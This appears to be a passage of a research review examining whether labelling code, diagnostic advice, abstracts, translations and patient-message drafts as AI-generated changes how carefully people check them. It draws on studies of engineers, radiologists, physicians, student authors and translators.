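Accounts of the results for male authors conflict. In HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Phyliss Jia Gai, one of the researchers, said that men's competence ratings stayed the same when they used AI. Çıtak reports that men's ratings fell by 0.41 points and women's by 0.83. In both accounts, the penalty was larger for women.

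Such a penalty could still weaken checking indirectly, by making labels less reliable. In a survey of 919 engineers at the same company, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty had adopted the tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Gai told HR Reporter that employees who have to disclose their AI use may lie about how much they use it. Reviewers who use labels to decide where to look would then check some AI-assisted code as if a person had written it alone.

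### Explaining the difference between the companies

Butler and colleagues think familiarity with AI is a likely reason they found no penalty. Of their participants, 97.8% used AI to generate code at least occasionally, and more than half did so often or always. At the other company, only 41% of engineers had tried the internal tool a year after its launch. There was no penalty among those who had adopted it, which fits this explanation.

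But those engineers had chosen to adopt the tool, and people who already thought well of AI were probably more likely to adopt it. The penalty may depend on attitudes engineers held before using the tool, in which case wider use would not necessarily remove it. The Microsoft data are too limited to test this, because only about ten of the 447 participants never used AI to write code.

Another possible reason is that many of the Microsoft engineers overlooked the label. Butler and colleagues calculate that a penalty as large as the one at the other company would be about −0.28 on their scale. Their interval ends at −0.130, so they can rule out an average effect of that size. An average includes people who never noticed the sentence, however. If 46% of reviewers noticed it and penalised the author by 0.28, while the rest were unaffected, the average effect would be:

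0.46 × (−0.28) ≈ −0.129

This is just inside the interval. The Microsoft result is therefore evidence against a penalty of that size only if roughly half or more of the reviewers noticed the label. That seems plausible, since the label was a sentence that took up much of a short message, but the evidence for it is indirect.

The designs also differ in how many authors each engineer rated, which could matter. Every Microsoft engineer reviewed two authors who had used AI and two who had not, so they could have guessed what the study was about and tried not to appear biased. Judging by the statistics Çıtak reports, each engineer at the other company rated only one author and so had no such contrast to notice.

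Butler and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may treat an autonomous AI differently from a person who uses AI as a tool. This could explain a difference from older studies, in which reviewers judged patches (small corrections to code) supposedly written by automated repair programs. It cannot explain the difference between the two companies, because the author in both experiments was a human with AI assistance.

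In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020), Huang, Leach and colleagues had 37 students judge 60 short pull requests from inside a brain scanner, with 25 seconds for each. The students accepted 78.0% of the pull requests credited to a machine, 79.7% of those credited to a man and 84.4% of those credited to a woman. Most of the gap between machines and humans comes from the high acceptance rate for women. With about 570 decisions under each label, chance could easily produce the 1.7-point difference between machines and men. Butler and colleagues, however, cite the study as evidence that reviewers reject machine-labelled patches more often.

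The students spent an average of 21.7 seconds on pull requests credited to machines and the same on those credited to men, although the 25-second limit left little room for a difference. When asked about bias, the students admitted to one against machines but not to one based on gender, even though the author's gender made more difference to their decisions. The gap between machines and men was so small that there is very little for the distinction between autonomous AI and AI as a tool to explain in this study.

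### Does the label help reviewers catch bugs?

Bertram and colleagues scored how accurately ten students judged code. Each student reviewed six patches to a Java charting program, three credited to a repair program and three to a human developer. Their accuracy was 65% for machine-labelled patches and 60% for human-labelled ones, and they spent just under six minutes on each kind. With only about 30 decisions per label, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

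The students seemed to spend more time on the code itself when they thought a human had written the patch, and more time on the tests when they thought a machine had. Tests are small programs that check whether the code works. This shift could be sensible, since repair programs often produce patches that pass the available tests without properly fixing the fault. The evidence is shaky, though. The paper reports F(1, 5) = 2.149 and a p-value below 0.05 for the overall shift, but that F statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2, so at least one of the figures is probably a misprint.

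Khojah and colleagues deliberately provided no tests, so their experiment could not have detected any shift in attention from the code to the tests. In ordinary reviews, some of the extra time they observed might go to the tests instead of the code. They also cite work by Tang and colleagues on people repairing code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Participants who knew that an AI had generated the code searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments.

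*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how reviewers come to trust AI-written pull requests, lists a much larger experiment that is well suited to this question. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept correct and incorrect revisions under human or AI labels. The entry describes the design but not the results. Because the developers judged both kinds of revision, the results could show whether an AI label makes reviewers better at telling correct revisions from incorrect ones or just more likely to reject both, which fixation times and comment counts cannot show.

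### Pull requests in real projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The reviewers were not taking part in a study. Most of the AI-generated pull requests received no review. When they were reviewed, AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the humans involved were often instructing an agent instead of assessing the code themselves. Human-written pull requests were more likely to be reviewed only by humans.

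Pull requests that a human and an AI produced together also received little outside attention. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), nobody else reviewed or commented on 79.0% of those merged into a project's code and 59.9% of those closed without merging.

The two papers give different impressions of pull requests from AI agents working alone. *On Autopilot?* found that only 1.3% of these closed without a comment or review from a contributor to the project. The papers may disagree partly because *On Autopilot?* counted even a brief comment as attention, whereas Duma and colleagues looked at reviews and separated those by humans from those by AI agents.

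None of these figures measures the effect of an AI label, because nobody assigned the labels at random. Developers may use AI for routine changes that need less review, and some may have permission to merge their own work. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics influenced whether a project merged the change more than other factors did, for both human and AI-generated pull requests. They also note that earlier research reported lower merge rates for AI-generated pull requests, but a project can reject a pull request without anyone reading it closely.

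The categories also overlap. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written pull requests, points out that a single change can mix AI generation with prompting, manual editing and human testing, which makes AI-assisted code hard to distinguish from AI-generated code during review. Some pull requests that researchers count as human-written may also contain undisclosed AI code. The field data still help to judge how far the laboratory results apply. Khojah's participants spent longer on labelled code when they were asked to review it, but in many real projects nobody else reviews the AI-assisted code.

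## Doctors weighing diagnostic advice credited to an AI or to a human

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) measured how often doctors accepted wrong advice, which most of the software experiments did not do for reviewers. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays. The physicians often read such X-rays but have less training in doing so than radiologists. Each case came with a short history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, which the researchers chose at random for each doctor.

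Human experts had written all of the advice. Some doctors read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Doctors in both groups also read that the source performed "on par with experts in the field". No group saw the advice without a label, so the experiment could only compare an AI label with one naming a competent human. Each doctor saw only one label, so none could compare the two and adjust their ratings to fit their views on AI.

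Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label had no detectable effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group.

The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if the doctor accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Doctors who rejected the advice had to suggest an alternative, but rejecting wrong advice counted as correct even if their alternative was also wrong. This therefore measures how well doctors judged when to overrule the advice.

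Some of the advice was right and some was wrong, so this design could have distinguished better checking from greater deference. Gaube and colleagues found no significant sign of either, but their estimates are imprecise. Judging by the published standard errors, the odds of a correct diagnosis could still be up to about twice as high under one label as under the other.

### How doctors handled the wrong advice

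Each doctor received wrong advice twice. With the AI and human labels combined, 27.5% of radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians followed it both times, while 28.3% of radiologists and 17.3% of the other physicians rejected it both times. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who followed it both times "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that a doctor consistently follows wrong advice.

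The percentages imply that radiologists followed about half of the wrong advice. If each radiologist had had a 50% chance of following each wrong suggestion, independently of the other, 25% would have followed both and 25% neither, which is close to what happened. The other physicians followed about 62% of the wrong advice, and the same calculation predicts that 39% would follow both suggestions and 14% neither. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, such as experience or attitude to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

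Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and about 38 points higher among the others. This makes it possible to estimate how often each group rejected right advice, and then to apply the formulas for sensitivity and threshold:

| Both labels combined | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 50% | 38% |
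| Right advice rejected | 10% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | about 1.3 | about 0.4 |
| Threshold | about 0.65 | about 0.50 |

In these estimates, the less expert physicians agreed with less of the advice overall than radiologists did and rejected correct advice more often. They followed more of the wrong advice because they were worse at telling it from the correct advice. This suggests that they did not have a stronger tendency to agree with advice, contrary to what Gaube and colleagues write.

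Doctors often had some sense that the advice was wrong. Radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than right advice, and both groups were less confident in diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. Like the students in Skitka's flight simulator, they did not always act on their doubts. Wrong advice was particularly damaging when the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers of X-rays are known to miss things.

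### A follow-up with only correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) used the same materials and labels with 223 physicians, but made all the advice correct. They also added arrows to some X-rays to show the area that supported the diagnosis. Their analysis covers six of the eight cases.

In the whole sample, the odds of correctly diagnosing X-rays without arrows were 2.1 times as high when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI (95% interval 1.22 to 3.59). For X-rays with arrows, the same model gives a ratio of about 1.2, although the difference between the two ratios is not significant.

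The evidence for the benefit claimed in the paper's title is stronger for the arrows than for the AI label. The arrows made physicians who were not radiologists 5.7% more accurate, a statistically significant difference. The label made them 4.2% more accurate and radiologists 3.2% more accurate, but neither difference was significant on its own. The researchers recruited fewer doctors than planned, so they may have missed small effects within each group.

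Even the result for the whole sample is hard to interpret. All the advice was correct, so doctors were counted as accurate whenever they agreed with it, and a doctor who clicked "agree" six times without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the AI label helped doctors recognise that the advice was right or made them readier to agree with any advice.

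Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because they wanted to test an ideal case, and because one error among so few cases might have convinced doctors that the adviser was incompetent. Based on the 2021 results, they assume that these doctors would have followed wrong advice too.

Radiologists in the earlier study had rated advice lower under the AI label, but those in this study rated it about the same under both labels. They were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses when they thought an AI agreed with them. Across all the doctors, the average rating for correct advice without arrows under the AI label rose from 4.96 in the earlier study to 5.28 in this one. Under the human label, it hardly changed. The researchers suggest that doctors in the earlier study had seen the AI make mistakes and forgave it less readily than they forgave a person, as Dietvorst and colleagues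 would predict. This is plausible, but the studies were two years apart and involved different doctors.

Gaube and colleagues recommend that later experiments record how long doctors take to read each case. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports response times, but for lay people. In each of two experiments, 46 participants looked at nearly 200 X-rays for each advice label and said whether they agreed with the advice about whether a bone was broken. They took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "Other participants", and 47 milliseconds longer than when it was labelled "Radiologists".

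The researchers' model of the decision process suggests that people generally wanted slightly more evidence before accepting or rejecting AI advice. This did not noticeably help them reject wrong advice. In the first experiment, the label had no detectable effect on how often they agreed with the advice. In the second, when the advice correctly stated that a bone was unbroken, they agreed slightly less often if it was credited to an AI (88%) than if it was credited to a radiologist (92%).

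### An AI prediction compared with a familiar test

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, measured how much weight doctors give to advice more finely than by recording whether they accept or reject a diagnosis. They surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians about fictional women who might have a urinary tract infection. Laboratory confirmation takes two to four days, so doctors have to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before they have the result.

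For each of six patients, the doctors estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered again. About half the doctors read that the result came from a dipstick, a quick urine test they used routinely. The others read that it came from an AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records and a dipstick test. This study therefore compared the AI tool with a familiar test, not with a human adviser as the X-ray studies did.

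Both groups read that the result would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones. Doctors call these figures a test's sensitivity and specificity, though "sensitivity" has a different meaning in signal detection theory. Because both groups read the same figures, the result should have changed the doctors' estimates by the same amount whatever its source.

Bayes' rule gives the size of that change. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has a 50% chance of being infected, and imagine 100 patients like her. Of the 50 who are infected, 40 will test positive and 10 negative. Of the 50 who are not, 20 will test positive and 30 negative. So 40 of the 60 patients with a positive result are infected, or 67%, compared with 10 of the 40 with a negative result, or 25%. The general rule uses odds:

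odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the result is among infected patients as among uninfected ones. It is 0.80 ÷ 0.40 = 2 for a positive result and 0.20 ÷ 0.60 = 1/3 for a negative one. Dividing the odds of infection by three changes them more than doubling them does, so the doctor should learn more from a negative result than from a positive one.

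Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly the doctors responded by raising the likelihood ratio to a power, which would be 1 for someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly. For the dipstick, the power was 1.07 after a positive result and 1.12 after a negative one. For the AI tool, it was 0.87 and 0.55. Applied to the doctor who starts at 50%, these figures give:

| Estimated chance of infection | Bayes' rule | Dipstick | AI tool |
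|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| After a negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The doctors fell short mainly in how they responded to negative AI results. Huang and colleagues think this is because doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but learn no such rule for the AI tool. The doctors had the same accuracy figures for both, but evidently did not work out what those figures implied.

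On average, the dipstick changed the doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points, and the AI tool changed them by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of the difference came from doctors who ignored the AI tool. Of those who saw its results, 34.1% changed their estimates by less than three points for most patients, compared with 6.7% of those who saw dipstick results.

It could have been reasonable for doctors to give the AI result less weight, because the tool drew on patients' records and doctors may have thought it repeated information they had already considered. But that gives no obvious reason to discount negative results more heavily than positive ones.

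### Effects on antibiotic prescribing

The clearest effect on treatment also followed negative results. Among doctors who had intended to prescribe antibiotics, 40% changed their minds after a negative dipstick result, and the share was 15 percentage points lower after a negative AI result (p = 0.037). Doctors were about equally likely to switch to prescribing after a positive result from either source.

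After a negative result, the overall prescribing rate was about 31% higher with the AI tool than with the dipstick (about four percentage points above the dipstick's 13.6%), but this difference was less certain (p = 0.09). The patients were fictional, so no one can say which prescriptions were mistakes. The results show that doctors were less willing to withhold antibiotics after a negative result from the AI tool than after one from the dipstick.

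In a second stage, doctors saw both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. Some read that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing new. They still changed their estimates about as much as doctors who read that the two results were independent. In a small comparison of 130 decisions, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result roughly doubled prescribing, from 8.5% to about 17%. Doctors who gave the AI too little weight on its own could therefore count the same evidence twice when a familiar test repeated it.

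These results come from a first encounter with a new tool. Huang and colleagues cite work by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues in which radiologists who received feedback over time became less likely to reject AI information, although some still rejected it.

### How far wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a striking example of over-reliance. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories, which help doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

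Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, who had more than 15 years' experience on average. That last group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), so its figures are the least certain.

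This experiment does not measure the effect of a label, because every radiologist believed that the suggestions came from an AI. The radiologists might have followed a senior colleague's wrong suggestions just as often. This is a serious possibility, because the doctors in Gaube and colleagues' study did badly with wrong advice whether it was credited to an AI or to a human.

Another limitation is that Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, rather than the same mammograms read with and without help. A more recent experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham did compare the same mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that highlighted suspicious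 areas. For cancers the tool failed to highlight, the median share readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Their eyes also paused slightly less often and for slightly less time on these cases.

The same readers became better at clearing healthy patients whose mammograms the tool had wrongly highlighted, with the share correctly cleared rising from 21% to 39%. They may have learned to dismiss the tool's false alarms, or they may have been reassured by low values of the suspicion score it displayed with each highlighted area. On one healthy patient's mammogram, the scores were 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the tool, but only two did with it. If the low scores reassured them, they were relying on the tool even here. In both kinds of case, readers reported fewer suspected cancers, so the tool may simply have raised their threshold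 for reporting one.

None of this means that doctors would do better without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. It also reviews a randomised trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

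### Why doctors both under-use and over-use advice

Doctors in the same specialty can both over-use and under-use advice. Radiologists followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment, but *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, describes earlier work in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and overlooked how far those predictions overlapped with what they already knew.

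The same doctor can reject right advice and follow wrong advice. In Gaube's 2021 experiment, physicians who were not radiologists rejected about a quarter of the right advice and followed more than half of the wrong advice. By the estimates above, they were correct in about 66% of cases, but would have scored 75% by agreeing with everything, since six of the eight suggestions were right. Radiologists scored about 80%. Someone who cannot tell which advice is wrong will give all of it similar weight, and so will trust the right advice too little and the wrong advice too much. Greater trust in AI would lead doctors to reject less of the right advice but follow more of the wrong advice.

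When doctors see the advice probably matters too. The Danish doctors estimated a probability before they saw the AI result, which may have made them reluctant to change their estimate much. Gaube's doctors saw the suggested diagnosis along with the X-ray. Gaube and colleagues think this may have anchored the doctors to the suggestion and led them to look for features that fitted it. They point out that doctors usually take a first look themselves before asking a colleague for advice.

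Stated opinions may also have matched behaviour in one study but not in another because the researchers measured different things. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' lower ratings of AI advice either reflected a difference too small to affect their diagnoses or did not reflect their real attitudes. A doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis from Dr Johnson and 70% sure of the same diagnosis from CHEST-AI may rate the AI lower but will probably accept both. The Danish survey would have recorded that ten-point difference.

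In that survey, doctors who expressed scepticism about the AI tool, or complained that they could not see how it worked, were more likely to have ignored it. But they gave their reasons after assessing the six patients, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. None mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Danish doctors rarely face malpractice claims. Liability may matter more to doctors in the United States, particularly if the AI's result stays in the patient's file.

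## Writers and doctors revising drafts they know came from an AI

A doctor who sends a patient an AI-drafted reply takes responsibility for every sentence, as does a researcher who submits an AI-drafted summary of a paper, whereas a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis only has to agree with it. People studying this work can compare the draft with the final text and count the changes.

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, made that comparison by having 297 people with a background in computer science revise research paper abstracts. Some abstracts were AI-generated and others were human-written. The researchers told about half the participants which kind they had and told the rest nothing about the source. All the labels were true, and both kinds of text had an unlabelled comparison group, which the experiments with teachers and radiologists lacked.

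### The task and the payments

The researchers chose 45 papers from leading conferences in 2024 and used the published abstracts as the human-written drafts. For the AI-written drafts, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract about 1,000 words of findings from each paper and write a new abstract from them. They checked the extracts for accuracy. Each participant, or "author", revised three abstracts with the matching extracts alongside. The editing software recorded every keystroke and blocked copying, to stop authors from having a chatbot do the revising.

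Authors earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three abstracts. They could also earn up to 50 cents for each of two predictions about whether reviewers would accept the abstract. The 159 reviewers did not know who or what had written the draft. They saw the revised abstract next to the published one and rated from 0 to 100 how well the revision did justice to the research. A rating above 50 counted as acceptance. Most reviewers earned $25, plus $8 if a randomly chosen rating was within ten points of the median of the three reviewers' ratings.

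These payments rewarded authors for pleasing reviewers. Finding factual errors would help them earn the payments only if a reviewer would notice a revision that contradicted the published abstract. Hazra and colleagues call these authors experts, but 80% were students, and none had done the research they were describing or put their name to the result.

### Knowing the source did not increase editing

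The researchers measured editing with edit distance, the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text.

| Draft | Did authors know the source? | Abstracts | Average edit distance | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 225 | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 219 | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-generated | No | 225 | 245 | 70.6% |
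| AI-generated | Yes | 222 | 211 | 77.3% |

The last two rows show the effect of the AI label. Authors who knew that a draft was AI-generated changed 35 fewer characters on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.176). The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about 85 fewer characters to 15 more. The label may therefore have cut editing by a third or had no effect, but it is unlikely to have increased editing by much more than 6%.

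Authors who knew that a draft was human-written changed 62 fewer characters (p = 0.045), which Hazra and colleagues interpret as restraint towards another person's work. This result is fragile because the test treated all the abstracts as independent, although each author revised three. A correlation of just 0.03 between an author's three edit distances would raise the p-value above 0.05. The real correlation is probably higher, since the researchers attribute most of the variation in editing to authors' individual styles.

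Hazra and colleagues also report that the amount of editing converged once authors knew the source. The gap in editing between human-written and AI-generated drafts shrank from 65 characters (p = 0.029) to 37 (p = 0.138). But that change of 28 characters has a standard error of about 40, so the experiment provides almost no evidence of convergence. The table fits a simpler pattern at least as well, in which authors who knew the source edited less, whether it was a human or AI. The reduction was about 48 characters, with a standard error of about 20 before allowing for authors who appear more than once. If it is real, it may have little to do with AI.

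Elsewhere the paper reports the opposite effect. It concludes that authors edited AI-generated abstracts more extensively when they knew the source, and in an analysis using Pangram, an automated AI detector, it says that disclosure significantly increased editing. Neither claim matches the averages of 245 and 211. After revision, Pangram stopped classifying 23% of the AI drafts as AI-generated when authors knew the source and 18% when they did not, a difference that was also not significant.

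The label may have affected some authors more than others. Those willing to use AI for writing edited AI drafts less when they knew the source, while the others edited about the same amount either way (p = 0.030). Among authors who did not know the source, those with doctorates edited AI drafts more heavily than human ones, while those without doctorates edited them less heavily (p = 0.012). The researchers tested many author characteristics, so one or two differences of this size could appear by chance.

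### Did more editing lead to acceptance?

Reviewers accepted AI-generated drafts somewhat more often when the authors had known the source (77.3% against 70.6%, p = 0.081). Hazra and colleagues suggest that editing partly explains this, because heavily edited abstracts were more likely to be accepted. But authors who knew the source edited these drafts less on average. If more editing helps, less editing should have lowered the acceptance rate, so the amount of editing cannot explain the increase.

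The scoring rule may also have created part of the link between editing and acceptance. The human-written drafts were published abstracts, so an author who left one unchanged gave the reviewers two identical texts to compare. The fair rating was 50, which the instructions defined as equally good, but the researchers counted 50 as a rejection. Authors therefore had to change a published abstract to get it accepted, even if it needed none. The rule matters less for AI drafts, which already differed from the published text. For both kinds of draft, skilled or conscientious authors may have edited more and also written better.

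### What an edit count measures

Careful checking does not always lead to edits. An author who compares every sentence with the extract and finds nothing wrong will record an edit distance of zero, the same as an author who never reads the draft. Hazra and colleagues planted no errors and told GPT-4o to add nothing that was not in the extract, so many of the AI drafts may have contained no false statements to correct. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), people who did not know the source of a translation edited only 37 of 150 machine-translated segments from German into English. This count does not show whether they checked all of the other 113 carefully or skimmed some of them.

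The size of an edit also doesn't show how much it matters. Changing "increased" to "decreased" reverses a finding but takes only two characters, far fewer than the 16 it takes to change "use" to "take advantage of", which adds nothing.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed the same writers' keystrokes in more detail, after dropping 22 sessions that seemed to involve AI help. They split the keystrokes into bursts and sorted these by whether they mainly added text, cut it, replaced it in place or restructured it. When writers with at least a master's degree, who supplied 37% of the data, knew that a draft was AI-generated, their share of restructuring fell by 16 percentage points and their share of replacement rose by 19. When they knew that a draft was human-written, restructuring rose by 11 points and replacement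 fell by 18. Less educated writers revised the two kinds of draft in much the same way.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. The people revising the drafts might equally have been removing phrases that sounded like AI, or have thought the structure was already good. Either way, a label can change the kind of editing people do without clearly changing the amount. None of the four categories separates a corrected fact from a reworded one. Hazra and colleagues found no reliable effect of disclosure alone on any of 36 measures of style.

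People also differ in what they think editing is for. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared language technology specialists with translators as they corrected machine translations. The translators' edit rate averaged 8.0, and the specialists' was more than ten points higher. The study suggests that the translators may have been following established guidelines for this kind of work, in which case their lower rate would not be evidence of how closely they read.

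The amount of text people edit can be a misleading measure of how carefully they check it. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators correct machine translations into Italian and Dutch that contained 13 planted critical errors, such as a missing "no" or an altered number. For some translators, the software highlighted passages that might be wrong. With highlights, the Italian group edited more than twice as much text as without them, while the Dutch group edited about a third less. But across the study, translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of the critical errors.

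Most of these translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors. The faster translators improved the texts about as much as the slower ones, so time was a poor guide to the quality of their work. These figures are rough because each condition had only three translators per language. All the translators knew that a machine had produced the text, so the highlights added information only about where to look, not about the source.

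### Translators who believed the wrong source

Translators call it "revision" when they correct a person's translation and "post-editing" when they correct a machine's, so the name of the job also labels the source. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality*, describe an experiment by Daems and Macken (2020) in which some professional translators thought they were revising human work when the text came from a machine, and others thought they were post-editing when the text came from a person.

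The professionals changed the machine translation most when they thought a person had written it, and this combination also produced the greatest improvement in quality. In Hazra's study, authors who knew a draft came from AI also edited it less, although the difference was not significant. But human translations also improved more when the professionals thought a machine had produced them. Neither a general trust in machines nor one in people can explain both translation results. The name of the task might explain the first, if translators feel freer to rewrite when "revising" than when "post-editing", but not the second.

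Li and Daems did not tell their participants the source at all. They gave 16 student translators one machine translation and one human translation from Chinese into English, asked them to guess the source of each, and had them correct the text. Each draft contained eight errors. Critical errors had a weight of 2 and minor errors a weight of 1, for a total of 14. The score subtracts any damage done:

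revision quality = (weight of errors corrected − weight of errors introduced) ÷ weight of all errors in the draft

This score measures checking much better than edit distance does, because rewriting a sound sentence earns no points and spoiling one loses them. The students scored poorly, with averages between 0.01 and 0.30. All eight who worked on the human translation of a literary essay guessed correctly that a person had written it, but only one noticed that "calendar" was misspelt.

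For the news text, students who thought a person had written the translation scored higher, with 0.29 against 0.20 on the machine version and 0.20 against 0.04 on the human version. However, the 0.29 is one student's score, and the scores on the human version come from two groups of four students. The students' beliefs may also have resulted from their checking, since they guessed the source from literal phrasing and mistranslated terms.

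### Doctors who sent faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct factual errors in drafts that they know are AI-generated. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation, editing each as they saw fit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained serious errors:

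- a misspelt medicine
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits.

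Editing a draft does not guarantee that a doctor will catch the error in it. Twenty doctors each reviewed four faulty drafts, and they missed the error in about 53 of the 80 reviews. In 28 to 36 of those, they sent the draft unedited. In the other 17 to 25, between a third and nearly half of the misses, they edited the draft but left the error in.

The errors in the blood clot case and the child's case are omissions. A doctor can find every sentence of a reply about stomach bugs reasonable and still miss what was left out. To notice the omission, the doctor has to work out from the patient's message what the reply should include, and a fluent draft makes that step easy to skip. Only five of the 20 doctors caught the error in the child's case.

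Knowing that AI had written the drafts was not enough to make these doctors check them well. After the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. But no group reviewed the same drafts without a label or under a colleague's name, so the simulation cannot show whether the label made doctors more or less careful. The label made them more careful if they would have missed 80% of the errors in a colleague's drafts, but less careful if they would have missed 50%. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were sound, but they did not test this by varying the share of faulty drafts.

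In ordinary practice, health professionals can ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 of them at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts the software offered. They probably discarded many drafts with obvious faults, which would make the messages they sent safer than the simulation suggests. Omissions are harder to catch this way because nothing on the page looks wrong.

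*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit AI drafts before sending them, and that researchers commonly used edit distance to describe the changes. Edit distance measures how much the text changed, so a doctor who rewrote the greeting but overlooked a blood clot would still appear to have reviewed the draft carefully.

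### Polished drafts and a label that invites criticism

For *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, the software company Atlassian had 903 office workers evaluate a draft proposal with two fundamental flaws. One group saw a version without AI polish, another saw a version that AI had polished, and a third saw the polished version marked "Early Draft". The polish made reviewers significantly less likely to spot the flaws, and the label almost entirely removed this effect.

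That fits Hazra's finding that authors who did not know the source rated AI-generated abstracts as more readable than human-written ones (73 out of 100 against 68) and edited readable drafts more lightly. However, "Early Draft" is not an AI label. Reviewers can tell from it that the work is unfinished and that criticism is welcome, whereas with "AI-generated" they have to guess at both. Atlassian also did not test the label on the unpolished version, so it may help people find faults in any document, polished or not.

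### Does signing the text make people check it?

People who sign a text have more to lose from its errors, so they should have a reason to check it. Skitka's flight simulator studies indirectly support this, since participants who felt the automated aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors. In interviews with six authors who took part in Hazra's study, some described feeling responsible for checking. One compared AI to an employee who "needs to prove itself", and another always double-checked its work for invented facts. Six interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, and on average the authors who knew a draft was AI-generated did not edit it more.

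Having to sign a draft may also lead people to check the wrong things. Signers have most reason to fix the faults their readers will notice. A patient can easily tell that a reply is curt or clumsy, but not that its vaccination advice is out of date. A busy doctor who cares about their reputation could therefore spend the minute they have on tone. Experience may further weaken the motive to check, because when most drafts are sound, careful checking usually finds nothing.

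Neither main study tested this. Hazra's reviewers never learned who had revised an abstract, and Biro's doctors were writing to fictional patients, who could not be harmed or complain. Researchers could plant errors in the drafts and separately randomise whether the drafts carry an AI label and whether the reviewer's name appears on the final text. The answer would matter particularly in healthcare, where some laws waive the AI label on a message once a clinician has reviewed it.

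## Readers judging posts, news and answers that carry an AI label

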